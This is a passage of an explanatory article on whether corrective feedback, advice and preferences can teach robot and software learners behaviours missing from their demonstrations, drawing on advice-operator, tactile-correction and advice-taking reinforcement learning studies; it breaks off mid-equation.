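# Teaching a learner behaviours absent from its demonstrations through corrective feedback

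## Demonstrations, feedback and what counts as a new behaviour

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, means training a robot or a computer program from recorded examples of a task. For example, a person steers a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf while a computer logs the sensor readings and motor commands. An algorithm then fits to that log a rule for choosing actions, which roboticists call a policy. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) defines the field as deriving policies from example mappings of states to actions. Language models begin similarly, by learning to continue text that people wrote.

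After a policy has been trained on demonstrations, a teacher gives corrective feedback by watching it act and adjusting its actions, scoring them, or explaining what should change. Researchers disagree about whether such feedback can produce behaviour that none of the demonstrations contained. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a demonstration to contain a behaviour.

### From recordings to a policy

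A demonstration is, in the simplest case, a list of pairs. Each pair joins a state x (joint angles, say, and a camera image) to the action u that the teacher took in that state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the most direct use of such a list, behaviour cloning, as a regression problem. An engineer picks a family of functions π_θ, for instance neural networks with adjustable weights θ, and a measure of the gap between the function's output and the teacher's action. An optimiser then changes θ until the gap is small across the dataset. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual quantity to minimise is

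L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(u | x) ]

where the average E runs over the recorded pairs. Minimising L raises the probability of the teacher's actions in the situations where the teacher took them.

No other situation appears in that formula. *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)* (2022) applies this strictly, leaving a policy undefined in any state that matches none of its learned rules. A neural network always outputs something, but far from the recorded demonstrations, that output depends on the network's design and chance details of training, and the teacher's data does little to constrain it.

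This matters more because the policy's own errors carry it away from the recordings. If the arm reaches the cup a centimetre too far left, where the teacher never was, its next action is a little worse, and the one after that starts even further from the recordings. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets in use is called covariate shift. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, conclude that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot is running. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robot car that copied an expert's right turn at one intersection can fail at an intersection the expert never visited.

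Gao and colleagues note that giving some recordings more weight than others cannot compensate for missing behaviours. The teacher's skill matters too. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes learners trained on demonstrations as tied to the information in the dataset and heavily limited by the quality of those demonstrations.

This is why training has a second stage. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes a common routine in which engineers pre-train a policy by imitation, run it on the real robot, and have a person correct its errors as they happen. A similar second stage is now common for language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems increasingly combine supervised examples with training on human preferences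 and with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

Robotics is moving in the same direction but has not got as far. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the large networks that turn images and an instruction into robot actions, Kadam and Parsa (2026) still describe further supervised training on the target robot as the default. They say reinforcement learning from deployed robots became practical at scale only very recently. So most language-model training, and a growing share of robot training, starts with imitation and then uses feedback.

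Some systems learn without robot demonstrations. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports on PEAR, which trained a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model to control robots from task-success rewards alone. The model's success rate on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

### Four kinds of feedback on one jerky motion

Suppose the arm carries a full cup towards the shelf, lurches halfway and spills. The teacher can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they leave the learner to work out.

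A teacher can correct a robot's reach by pushing its wrist back onto a steadier line, or by telling it to cut its speed by a third over the second half of the reach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of motion ξ, where ξ + Δξ must be better than ξ. The teacher needs to know only how this attempt could improve, and the correction gives the learner the direction of the change and often its size.

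The teacher can instead give the attempt a score, such as three out of ten. This evaluative feedback doesn't show whether the lurch, the grip or the slow start lowered the score, or what a better motion would be. The learner has to find one by varying its attempts and seeing which score higher. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes this difference in its account of Recap, a method that uses both kinds of feedback. A policy that only copied its own past attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. Recap therefore relies on an expert who shows how to fix the mistake ("coaching"), or on reinforcement learning, which uses the overall outcome of an episode to judge which behaviours are better.

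To give a preference, the teacher watches two attempts and picks the better one, even if the learner spilled in both and only spilled less in one. An engineer can use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores attempts in the teacher's place.

Advice is a rule or a verbal instruction, such as "carry full cups more gently". One such sentence covers every full cup the robot carries, which no single correction does. But a person or a program has to translate "gently" into motor commands.

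*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) compares versions of three of these on a simulated robot car following paths through houses. At every step the car chose among 64 candidate paths, each a metre long, and a programmed teacher gave feedback if the choice was bad enough. In one condition, the teacher named the best of the 64. In another, the teacher chose between the car's path and a random one. The last condition imitated a spoken remark such as "avoid doors". If the car had passed too close to a door, the teacher penalised every candidate that was at least as close, and no others.

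In the house where the teacher wanted the car to keep away from doors, all three forms of feedback brought the car's error near zero within 5,000 steps, even though a preference between two paths conveys at most one bit of information and naming one path in 64 can convey up to six. A policy cloned from 50 labelled actions kept its initial error because it received no further training. In the other two houses, every method levelled off at a substantial error, which the paper attributes to teachers whose threshold for objecting was too high. All the teachers were programs that judged consistently, and a person saying "avoid doors" would be less consistent.

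Schmittle and colleagues, like many researchers, use "corrective feedback" for all these kinds of feedback, including preferences and rewards. It is useful to reserve the narrower term "correction" for feedback that gives a direction of change. Argall, in *Learning Robot Motion Control*, pairs corrective feedback with demonstration so that people can teach robots as they teach other people, which involves more than scoring their performance.

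### Five senses of "absent from the demonstrations"

In the mildest sense, a behaviour is new when it answers a situation that was not demonstrated but lies between situations that were. For example, the teacher has demonstrated placing cups at the left and right ends of a shelf, and the robot must now place one in the middle. A function fitted to those demonstrations will give a path roughly halfway between them, provided its output changes gradually from one end to the other. Roboticists expect any decent learner to do this before it receives feedback. *Task-Adaptive Robot Learning from Demonstration with Gaussian Process Models under Replication* (2020) includes this in its problem definition, which requires the policy to infer the path for a new set of task variables. Interpolation is no longer enough if there is a vase in the middle of the shelf.

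Recorded pairs can also fail to capture properties of the whole motion, because each pair covers one instant. Smoothness depends on how the instants follow one another, so a policy can match every recorded position to within a millimetre and still shake. The *Task-Adaptive Robot Learning* paper lists continuous and smooth paths as a requirement separate from generalising from the demonstrations. Force limits raise a similar difficulty. If a robot learns to wipe a glass table from a log of positions without forces, it may follow its teacher's path exactly but press hard enough to crack the glass, and nothing in the data would mark this as an error.

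A new behaviour can also be a new combination of demonstrated parts. For example, a kitchen robot has learned to open a drawer and, separately, to set a cup down on the counter, and its owner asks for the cup in the drawer. The transition between the two skills is new, because no demonstration of setting down a cup starts with the arm at the drawer handle and an open drawer in its way. Designers can extend a robot's abilities considerably by recombining parts. Welte and Rayyes cite a system called DexSkills that chains 20 primitive hand skills into longer tasks, such as lifting and moving a box.

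Using a different strategy for the same task takes the learner further from its demonstrations. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of the head, where the spoon tends to slip out of the gripper. If every demonstration uses that grip, the strategy of gripping the handle is absent from the demonstrations.

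Interpolation will not supply a missing strategy, and it can do harm even when the recordings show both strategies. Gao and colleagues note that a cup can be held by its handle or its rim, but the average of the two can be no grasp at all. Plain regression produces such averages because the mean is the single answer with the smallest squared error. Interpolation therefore fails between two ways of holding a cup, although it helped between two ends of a shelf. In one insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, Gao and colleagues report that a method able to keep alternatives apart succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 6.7% for regression. The averaged grasp is also, strictly speaking, a behaviour absent from the demonstrations, but it is easy to produce a new behaviour if it does not have to work.

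In the strongest sense, a new behaviour is one the learner never produces at all. Suppose a robot that has only ever picked objects straight up has to pick up a playing card lying flat on a table. The card is too thin to pinch, but the robot could pick it up by first sliding it to the table's edge. If the robot never slides anything in as many attempts as it is practical to run, sliding lies outside what researchers call its accessible support, and a teacher who only scores attempts will have no slides to score.

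This last sense is checked differently from the others. An engineer can search the recordings to find out whether a motion, a combination or a strategy is absent from them, but she has to run the learner to find out whether it ever produces it. The two checks can disagree. A policy with some randomness or other training may do things no demonstrator did. It may also fail to do things the demonstrators did. Gao and colleagues note, for example, that flow matching, a common training objective for robot policies, does not guarantee that the policy will ever sample every demonstrated strategy.

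Many disputes about new behaviour come from mixing up these senses. Suppose that after a week of scoring, the arm carries full cups without spilling. One engineer finds no smooth carry in the recordings and concludes that feedback taught the robot something new. Her colleague runs the old policy two hundred times, finds nine smooth carries, and concludes that feedback taught it nothing new. Both counted correctly, but they used different senses of "new". The same disagreement can arise over the simulated car. Its routes around the doors were assembled entirely from one-metre pieces that were on the menu of 64 from the start, so whether they count as new depends on whether one looks at the whole route or at its pieces.

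### Three views of what feedback does

The debate is most active over language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviours or only raises the probability of correct behaviours it already had. Zhao and colleagues draw much the same contrast between "effective support expansion", which makes useful behaviours more reliably reachable, and "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour within the range the model already reaches. Across robots and language models, there are three positions.

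Some researchers hold that feedback itself conveys new behaviour. A correction or a piece of advice contains information that the demonstrations lacked, and the learner can learn from it much as it would from another demonstration.

Others see feedback as guiding a search. If a learner keeps producing varied attempts, repeated scores or preferences can steer it towards a behaviour nobody demonstrated, even though they don't contain that behaviour themselves.

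The remaining view is that feedback only selects among behaviours a policy already produces, making some more likely and others less likely. On this view, a behaviour that seems new is one the policy previously produced only rarely.

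## The case that corrections add new behaviour: robots guided to tasks they were never shown

Suppose a robot keeps reaching for a cylinder with its palm turned the wrong way. If a teacher turns its wrist by hand on the first attempt, the robot's log then contains the right angle. If the teacher only scored the attempts, even a hundred low scores would not show which way to turn the wrist.

The main argument that feedback itself conveys new behaviour is that the learner does not have to find the better action by chance. Argall, Sauser and Billard (2010), in *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, argue that this advantage is particularly relevant when a teacher is steering a policy towards something new.

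If corrections can add new behaviour, a few of them should take a robot from complete failure to frequent success at a task nobody has demonstrated. The roboticist Brenna Argall and several co-authors worked on this from 2008, first with a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University and later with a humanoid at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

### From "faster" to new training data

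Correcting a moving robot is awkward because its policy outputs exact numbers and does so quickly, two difficulties identified in *Mobile robot motion control from demonstration and corrective feedback* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2010). If a policy sets the wheel speeds thirty times a second, five seconds of driving involves 150 decisions, too many for a teacher to correct by typing in better speeds.

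An advice-operator lets the teacher correct all 150 at once. It is a function, written in advance, that takes recorded observation-action pairs and returns altered ones. The teacher chooses the function, and the computer calculates the changes. Argall, Sauser and colleagues (2010), in *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction*, give "increase speed" as an example.

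*Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) presents Advice-Operator Policy Improvement, a training method built on such functions. Suppose a teacher has driven a robot down a corridor several times, never faster than 1.0 metre per second. The robot then drives the corridor under its own policy while a computer logs every observation and action. On a straight, empty stretch where it could safely go faster, the robot keeps to 1.0 metre per second.

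The teacher marks that stretch. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) describes a version in which the software records the robot's positions and headings alongside the observations and actions behind them, so it can match any part of the path to the decisions that produced it. The teacher then applies an operator that increases speed by 20%. For each of the 150 observation-action pairs, the operator keeps the observation and changes the speed from 1.0 to 1.2. The computer adds the altered pairs to the demonstrations and refits the policy.

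Whether the correction gives the robot a new behaviour depends partly on how the robot turns data into actions. The 2012 experiments used locally weighted averaging, which averages the recorded actions and gives the most weight to those recorded in similar situations. A weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, so before the correction this robot could not drive faster than 1.0 metre per second, whatever the weights. After the correction, if four nearby demonstrated pairs each have a weight of 0.1 and one altered pair has a weight of 1, the robot drives at (4 × 0.1 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.2) / 1.4, or about 1.14 metres per second. The teacher can watch that faster run and apply "20% faster" again, which adds speeds of about 1.37 metres per second to the data.

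The robot visited the places in the altered pairs, but neither it nor the teacher drove through them at 1.2 metres per second. At that speed, the robot may reach the next corner too fast to turn. The operator cannot predict this, so the teacher has to watch another run, and perhaps mark the approach to the corner and reduce the speed there.

People also have to decide beforehand which changes a teacher can ask for. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* lists six basic operators and three more that its authors built by combining simpler ones. They suggest basing the size of an operator's change on the robot's specifications or, if those don't give a figure, on the average rate of change in the demonstrations. The robot's physical limits or its control system set the maximum. If no operator makes the kind of change a teacher wants, the teacher has to build a new operator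 first.

In their 2008 study, Argall and colleagues tested the method on a Segway RMP, a two-wheeled robot that must balance as it drives. The robot had to reach a target position. Corrections improved both its success and its accuracy, and it performed about as well as, or better than, it did when given more demonstrations instead.

One advantage of corrections is that they can use states the robot has already reached. To demonstrate how to recover from an error, a teacher first has to put the robot back in the same situation. Argall's doctoral thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* (2009), points out that returning a mobile robot to an exact state can take a lot of effort and is often impossible. An advice-operator works on the log of the robot's run, so the robot needs to have been in that state only once. The new data also covers the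 states that the policy's own errors lead to, where demonstrations tend to be missing.

The 2012 study directly compared corrections with extra demonstrations. The two produced data in different areas of both the state space and the action space, and Argall and colleagues found that corrections improved the policy more, with smaller datasets. This fairly directly supports the view that corrections add something demonstrations lack. However, one of the authors gave both the demonstrations and the feedback, which rules out a difference in skill between two teachers but also means the corrections came from someone who knew the operators unusually well.

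In all of this, the robot was improving at a task it had already been shown, so a new speed in a familiar corridor is only a modest novelty. In *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) describe the teacher's job as correcting the poorly performing portions of a run, and compare this with a simpler method in which the teacher only flags those portions as bad.

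### Building a longer drive from short ones

In *Learning mobile robot motion control from demonstrated primitives and human feedback*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) taught a simulated robot several simple motions, known as motion primitives, and then had it combine them into a larger motion for a task that nobody had demonstrated. They call this scaffolding.

The robot first runs each primitive separately while the teacher corrects it. It then attempts the whole task, and the teacher corrects that too. Earlier researchers had engineers write the primitives by hand or had a person join them together, but Argall and colleagues explain that their learning algorithm combines the primitives automatically.

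Suppose the primitives are driving straight and turning left or right, and the new task is to follow a winding road. Every demonstrated turn began at walking pace because the teacher demonstrated turns separately. On the new road, the robot enters its first bend at full speed from a straight. Neither primitive has data for this, so the robot turns too wide. In the second stage, the teacher marks the last few metres before the bend and applies an operator that slows the robot down. The resulting data describes braking for a bend, which neither primitive includes.

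In the simulation, the robot learned to perform the undemonstrated task. Feedback improved its success, speed and efficiency and, according to the paper, both aided and enabled policy development. A journal version, *Teacher feedback to scaffold and refine demonstrated motion primitives* (Argall, Veloso and Browning, 2011), adds that this approach is practical because some complex tasks are difficult to demonstrate in full. For example, a teacher who can't drive a whole road well may still be able to demonstrate parts of it and then give feedback on the transitions between them.

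This behaviour is new in that it combines demonstrated parts in a new way. Most of the motion in the finished task comes from the demonstrations, and the corrections make the parts work together. The worse the parts fit together without corrections, the more the corrections contribute. Their contribution is easier to judge in the EPFL experiments, which started with a policy that failed completely at the new task.

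### A humanoid learns to grasp a cylinder from demonstrations with a ball

At EPFL, Argall, Eric Sauser and Aude Billard worked with the iCub, a small humanoid with 53 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), including seven in each arm. To demonstrate a grasp, a teacher wore motion sensors on the arm and hand, and the robot's arm copied the teacher's. Precise demonstrations are hard to give this way because the teacher controls seven joints at once on a body of a different shape.

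The teacher corrected the robot by touch, using four touchpads around its forearm near the wrist and a fifth on the back of its hand. When the teacher slid two fingers along opposite pads, the hand shifted or rotated, depending on whether the fingers moved in the same direction. The software kept that adjustment for the rest of the run, so the teacher could let go. Because the pads responded slowly, the robot paused while the teacher made each adjustment.

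The robot's policy was a statistical summary of the demonstrations. For each moment of the motion, it gave an average hand pose (position and orientation) and an envelope of variation around that average. The envelope was wider where the demonstrations differed more. During a run, the hand could deviate from the average by up to two standard deviations.

Tactile Policy Correction, a method from Argall and colleagues, uses touch in two ways. Refinement is meant to improve performance on the demonstrated task, so the software records the corrected run and adds it to the demonstrations. Reuse is meant to produce a different task, and here the software changes the existing demonstrations. If the teacher moved the robot's hand by some amount halfway through the run, the software shifts the halfway point of every stored demonstration by the same amount. It then fits a new policy to the shifted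 data and leaves the original policy unchanged.

Shifting the original demonstrations makes their average match the teacher's correction. Suppose four demonstrations all place the hand at 0 at a certain moment, and the teacher's correction moves it to 10. If the software adds the corrected run as a fifth example with equal weight, the average position becomes only 2. If it shifts all four demonstrations by 10, the average becomes 10.

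Averaging would also make the envelope too wide. The four original points are identical, so their standard deviation is 0. Adding the fifth point raises it to 4, and the policy then accepts hand positions from −6 to 10, most of which suit neither task. Shifting keeps the standard deviation at 0 because all the points move together.

The actual refinement rule is less timid than this, because it does not always use equal weights. If s is the size of the envelope at a given moment and s_max is its largest size during the motion, each corrected point gets the weight

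w = 1 − s / (2 s_max)

and each demonstrated point gets 1 − w. Where the envelope is widest, both weights are one half and the average is 2, as before. Where the envelope is half as wide, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the average rises to about 4.3. The reasoning is that where demonstrations agree closely, the task probably demands precision, so a teacher who changes something there must have a good reason. Even so, several rounds of refinement might be needed to cover the distance that reuse covers in one.

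The researchers first tested refinement on four policies for grasping a ball, a cylinder, a tray with the right hand and a tray with the left hand. Each policy was trained on four demonstrations. They checked each one at 21 final hand poses: the policy's average, 14 at the edges of its envelope and six random points inside it. A pose counted as a success if the robot could grasp the object from there. Average success rose from 81.0% to 92.9% after touch corrections, but fell to 75.0% when the teachers instead gave four more demonstrations of each task.

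Extra demonstrations made things worse because the teachers couldn't steer the arm precisely enough, and their unintended variations widened the envelope. Touch let them adjust one dimension at a time. For example, a hand can hold a cylinder at many points along its length but must line up with its axis, and a teacher could convey this by touch but not by remote control. However, the 21 test poses scaled with each policy's envelope, so a policy with a narrower envelope faced an easier test. The percentages measure how reliable each policy was within that envelope.

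The experiment with undemonstrated tasks began with four demonstrations of grasping the ball, which the teacher then refined by touch. The ball policy never grasped the cylinder, because the cylinder needs a different hand orientation. The teacher then guided the hand through a single run with the cylinder, and the software shifted the stored data to match. The new policy succeeded 85.7% of the time. The refined cylinder policy was then tried on the tray and never grasped it, but after one guided run the success rate was 88.9%. These figures are averages over three repetitions of the whole sequence, so 85.7% corresponds to 54 successes in 63 tests.

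In a second set of three repetitions, the researchers chose an order they expected to work less well. The robot began with demonstrations of the tray. It then learned the ball from the tray, and the cylinder from the ball.

| Policy | How it began | Success before refinement | Success after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | four demonstrations | 68.3% | 96.8% |
| Cylinder | shifted from ball | 85.7% | 93.7% |
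| Tray, right hand | shifted from cylinder | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| Tray, left hand | mirrored from right | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Ball, in the second order | shifted from tray | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| Cylinder, in the second order | shifted from that ball policy | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The ball policy learned from the tray did worse than the one that began with demonstrations, both before and after refinement. Its results also varied widely between repetitions. Even the average hand pose, which worked every time for every other policy, failed in one repetition out of three. Argall and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reuse a policy when the new task allows more variation than the old one. A hand can hold a tray at many places along its edge, and the ball policy kept that variation because shifting the data does not narrow its range.

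The cylinder did better in the second order than in the first, which the researchers had not predicted. They mention as a possible cause that a different teacher gave the corrections in the second order. With three repetitions and one teacher for each order, it is hard to separate the effect of the order from that of the teacher. Neither teacher was a robotics novice, so the experiment also can't show how well an ordinary user would do.

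The group also tried the method on other tasks, with less measurement. *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control* (Argall, Sauser and Billard), an early account of the iCub work, describes how one person demonstrated grasping a ball and another used touch to extend the policy to a ball in a new place and to a bottle. In a later two-handed task, the robot learned from four demonstrations to hold a basket in one hand and drop a ball into it with the other. The teacher then guided it to do the same with a cylinder, which is longer and has to turn to clear the rim. The guided run added a large rotation about midway through the motion. After two more corrected runs, the rotation came earlier and went further.

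The zeros are the most important numbers in these experiments. The ball policy failed to grasp the cylinder at every pose tested, so a scorer would have had no successes to reward. Anyone who believes that feedback only selects among existing behaviours would have to say that the cylinder grasp was hidden somewhere in the ball policy, outside its envelope.

### When the teacher knows only the direction

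Touch and advice-operators both require the teacher to specify how large a correction should be. Often a teacher knows that the robot should have swung harder, but not by how much. Some motions are also too fast for anyone to push the robot safely while it moves.

Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, studied corrections that contain only a direction. Their method builds on COACH, which stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Just after the robot acts, the teacher signals "more" or "less" for one component of the action, for instance by pressing a key. The learner treats its error as

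error = h × e

where h is +1 or −1, according to the key, and e is a fixed amount that an engineer chose at the start. The learner changes its policy to reduce that error.

COACH learns to predict the teacher's signals and uses those predictions to adjust the size of each correction, since no fixed size would suit both large and small changes. If a teacher presses "more" five times in a row at the same point in the motion, the prediction grows stronger and the learner takes larger steps. If the presses alternate between "more" and "less", the teacher is probably fine-tuning, and the steps shrink. The teacher can therefore influence the size of a correction using only one-bit signals.

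Celemin and colleagues combined these signals with policy search, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the robot tries several random variations of its motion, scores them with a reward function and moves its policy towards the better ones. The teacher's corrections guide which variations the robot tries. A bad correction leads to a low reward, so the robot can use the scores to detect the teacher's mistakes.

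One test was ball-in-a-cup, in which a robot swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. A teacher may be unable to demonstrate this task. If the ball is heavy and the robot can't accelerate hard enough to toss it up in one go, the robot will need several swings, and the teacher may not know how many. But the teacher can watch an attempt and see that the last swing was too weak. The method assumes that teachers also learn, improving their corrections as they see the effects of earlier ones.

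Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the combined method reached higher rewards and learned 4 to 40 times faster. It was four times faster in ball-in-a-cup and tens of times faster with a simulated arm of 50 joints. One likely reason for the larger gain is that the teacher corrected the path of the hand, and the method translated this into joint movements. Extra joints make a random search much harder without making it harder for the teacher to see where the hand should have gone.

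These results support a weaker claim than the iCub results do. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also made progress on these tasks, so corrections mostly saved time. That can still matter a great deal on a real robot, because the robot wears out and its operators lose patience. If a behaviour takes forty times as many attempts to find without corrections, the robot may never find it in practice.

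In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) use directional feedback such as "more to the left", which they call relative feedback. They consider it a good compromise between demonstrations, which can be hard to collect, and simple good-or-bad signals, which contain little information.

### Taking over from a large robot model

The largest current robot policies are vision-language-action models, and people usually correct them by remote control. A person watches the robot work, takes over when something goes wrong, gets it out of trouble and hands control back. Physical Intelligence used this kind of correction in Recap, its method for training the model π*0.6. Recap treats the person's actions during a takeover as good, and scores the robot's own actions using a learned estimate of how much each one helped.

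A takeover adds behaviour because competent demonstrators rarely make the robot's mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from them. Hundreds of recordings may show how to pick up a standing cup and none how to right a fallen one, because no demonstrator knocked a cup over. If the robot knocks one over and a person takes control to right it, the data then includes that recovery.

Recap starts from demonstrations of the task it is meant to improve, so these takeovers mostly add recoveries and repairs to a task the robot has already seen. This is closer to the iCub's refinement than to its reuse. Because Recap also uses reinforcement learning, its overall gains don't show how much the corrections contributed.

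A takeover is also hard to classify as either a correction or a demonstration. An advice-operator or a push on the wrist changes something the robot did, but during a takeover the person produces every action, as in the original recordings. The only difference from those recordings is that the robot's own actions determined the starting point.

### How much of the new behaviour came from the teacher

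Because of that blurring, one could object that a correction is just a short demonstration, and so can teach something the first demonstrations lacked, as any extra demonstration could. The teacher would then have supplied the new behaviour, and the learner would only have stored it. The EPFL group's own description can be read this way. Argall and colleagues write that, in refinement, the corrected run "is treated as a new demonstration for the policy".

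There is a good deal of truth in this. The teacher knew how a hand should grasp a cylinder and turned the robot's hand to match. The robot could not have found the sideways grasp through Tactile Policy Correction if the teacher had not known it.

But corrections can work where further demonstrations fail, which weakens the objection. On the iCub, four more demonstrations lowered the success rate, while corrections by touch from the same people raised it. Celemin and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts used COACH to train good policies for tasks they could not perform by remote control. A teacher may need much less knowledge to recognise a fault and say which way to fix it than to demonstrate the task, so the finished behaviour can be better than anything the teacher could have shown.

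The learner also contributed to the cylinder grasp. The teacher guided the hand along one path to one final pose, but the resulting policy succeeded from most of the 21 poses tested, only one of which the teacher had used. The software made this possible by carrying over the spread of the ball demonstrations to the new task. The tray shows this carry-over more clearly. During refinement, the teacher had conveyed that the hand could be anywhere along the cylinder's length. After the shift to the tray, the same elongated range of hand positions lay along the tray's edge, where it was again correct, so nobody had to reteach it.

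This worked because the tasks were similar. In each, the robot moved its hand to an object at a fixed, known place, and a separate program closed the fingers. The policy set the hand's pose according to elapsed time, without sensing the object. The teacher had to change the hand's orientation to adapt the ball task to the cylinder, and both its orientation and position to adapt the cylinder task to the tray. No task required the robot to perform steps in a different order or react to something unexpected.

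In principle, the same procedure could teach a very different task, since a teacher can move the hand by any amount at any moment. But to turn a ball grasp into opening a drawer, the teacher would have to correct nearly every instant of the run. The ball demonstrations would then contribute almost nothing, and their spread would probably be wrong for a drawer handle. The teacher would in effect be giving a complete demonstration, slowly, through touchpads. Argall and colleagues suggest that the amount of correction a new task needs roughly measures how different it is from the old one, and that beyond some difference ordinary demonstration works better.

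The same measure can be used to estimate how much of a new behaviour comes from the old data and how much from the teacher. When a task needs only a small correction, most of the behaviour comes from the old data and the teacher redirects it with a few touches, but the teacher provides nearly all of it when the correction is large. The iCub experiments all needed fairly small corrections, and they did not include a task far enough from the demonstrations for the method to fail.

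They also leave open what the robot should conclude from a correction. The software treated each touch as a displacement to apply at the same moment in every later run. It would have done so even if the teacher had moved the hand only to avoid a mug that was on the table that day. Other researchers try to infer the person's objective from a push. Repeating the displacement was enough for the iCub because each policy dealt with one object in one place, so the same correction was right every time.

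## The case that advice adds new behaviour: rules and spoken instructions

A teacher could say "keep clear of mugs" instead of pushing the iCub's hand away from one. That instruction includes the condition for applying it, so it covers mugs in other places and tasks, including mugs the robot has never encountered. An advice-operator also changes many actions at once, but only along a stretch of recorded motion the teacher has marked.

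The sentence also leaves out direction and distance, and a robot can't use it unless it can tell a mug from a bowl.

The idea of improving a machine by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic. A user would change its behaviour by adding sentences, without having to know how the program worked. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program should deduce that he must walk to his car and then drive, using statements about where he and the car are and where one can walk and drive. Nobody has to demonstrate the trip, because the plan follows from the statements taken together.

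This is the case for advice in its purest form, but it assumes that the statements are true and that someone has already connected the words "car" and "walk" to objects and actions in the world. Later researchers had to handle bad advice and machines that receive only sensor readings.

### A rule compiled into a neural network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person advise a program while it learned by trial and error. The person watched the program act and occasionally typed a rule in a simple programming language. Their software then built the rule into the program's neural network, where further trial and error could revise it.

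They had introduced the method two years earlier in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994). They tested it in a game on a 7-by-7 grid, where an agent collected rewards, avoided obstacles, and fled from or eliminated enemies. At each step the agent could move or push in one of four directions, or do nothing. Its network used sensor readings to estimate the long-run reward that would follow each action. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from.

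Nandivada's *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000), a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, includes one of the sample rules. Under this rule, if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north to get around the obstacle.

The software first translates the rule's terms into conditions on the agent's sensor readings, using definitions that people supplied in advance. The sensors measure what share of each surrounding sector each kind of object fills, so "an enemy is near and to the west" becomes a condition on some of those shares.

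Next, the software adds a new unit to the network that switches on only when both conditions hold. For example, if each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit has a threshold of 6, two true conditions total 8 and switch the unit on, while one totals only 4 and leaves it off. A connection from this unit to the "move east" output raises the estimated value of moving east. For the next step, a second new unit switches on if the first unit was on a moment ago and the agent has just moved east, and it raises the value of moving north.

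The agent can now carry out the two-step manoeuvre the first time the situation arises, even if it has never tried it. From then on, the rule is just a set of adjustable weights. Suppose the network, using the rule, estimates the value of moving east at 0.7, but the reward that follows plus the estimated value of the new position is only 0.4. The learning algorithm then lowers the weights that contributed to the overestimate. If this keeps happening, the advice gradually loses its effect.

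In the main 1994 experiment, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. The comparison agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada's slides give these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
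| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The gains match the content of the advice, which a general boost to learning would not explain. Agents told how to eliminate enemies captured almost three times as many as unadvised agents, and agents told what to do when surrounded survived longest. The timing of the advice made little difference, whether it came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. The 1996 paper also reports that a second round of advice could bring further gains.

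In *Paper Review #5*, a student review of the 1994 paper, Gustafson (2000) called the improvements minor and doubted that the method reduced the training needed, since the added units also need training. Calling the improvements minor seems harsh, since total reward rose by 30% to 52% for the same number of episodes. But agents without advice also occasionally captured an enemy, so the figures mostly show that advice made a rare behaviour more common.

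*Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example that separates the effect of the advice from that of the demonstrations. The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means it watches a demonstrator and tries to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices. It must then get from the bottom-left corner of a 10-by-10 grid to the top-right corner by moving north, east or north-east.

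Kunapuli and colleagues made the demonstrator move at random. From random moves, the learner could infer only that every square was worth zero, so it moved at random too. They then added nine pieces of advice, one for each square on the diagonal before the goal, each stating that moving north-east was better there than moving north or east. Each piece becomes an inequality. If Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in square s, the learned rewards should satisfy

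Q(s, north-east) − Q(s, north) ≥ ζ
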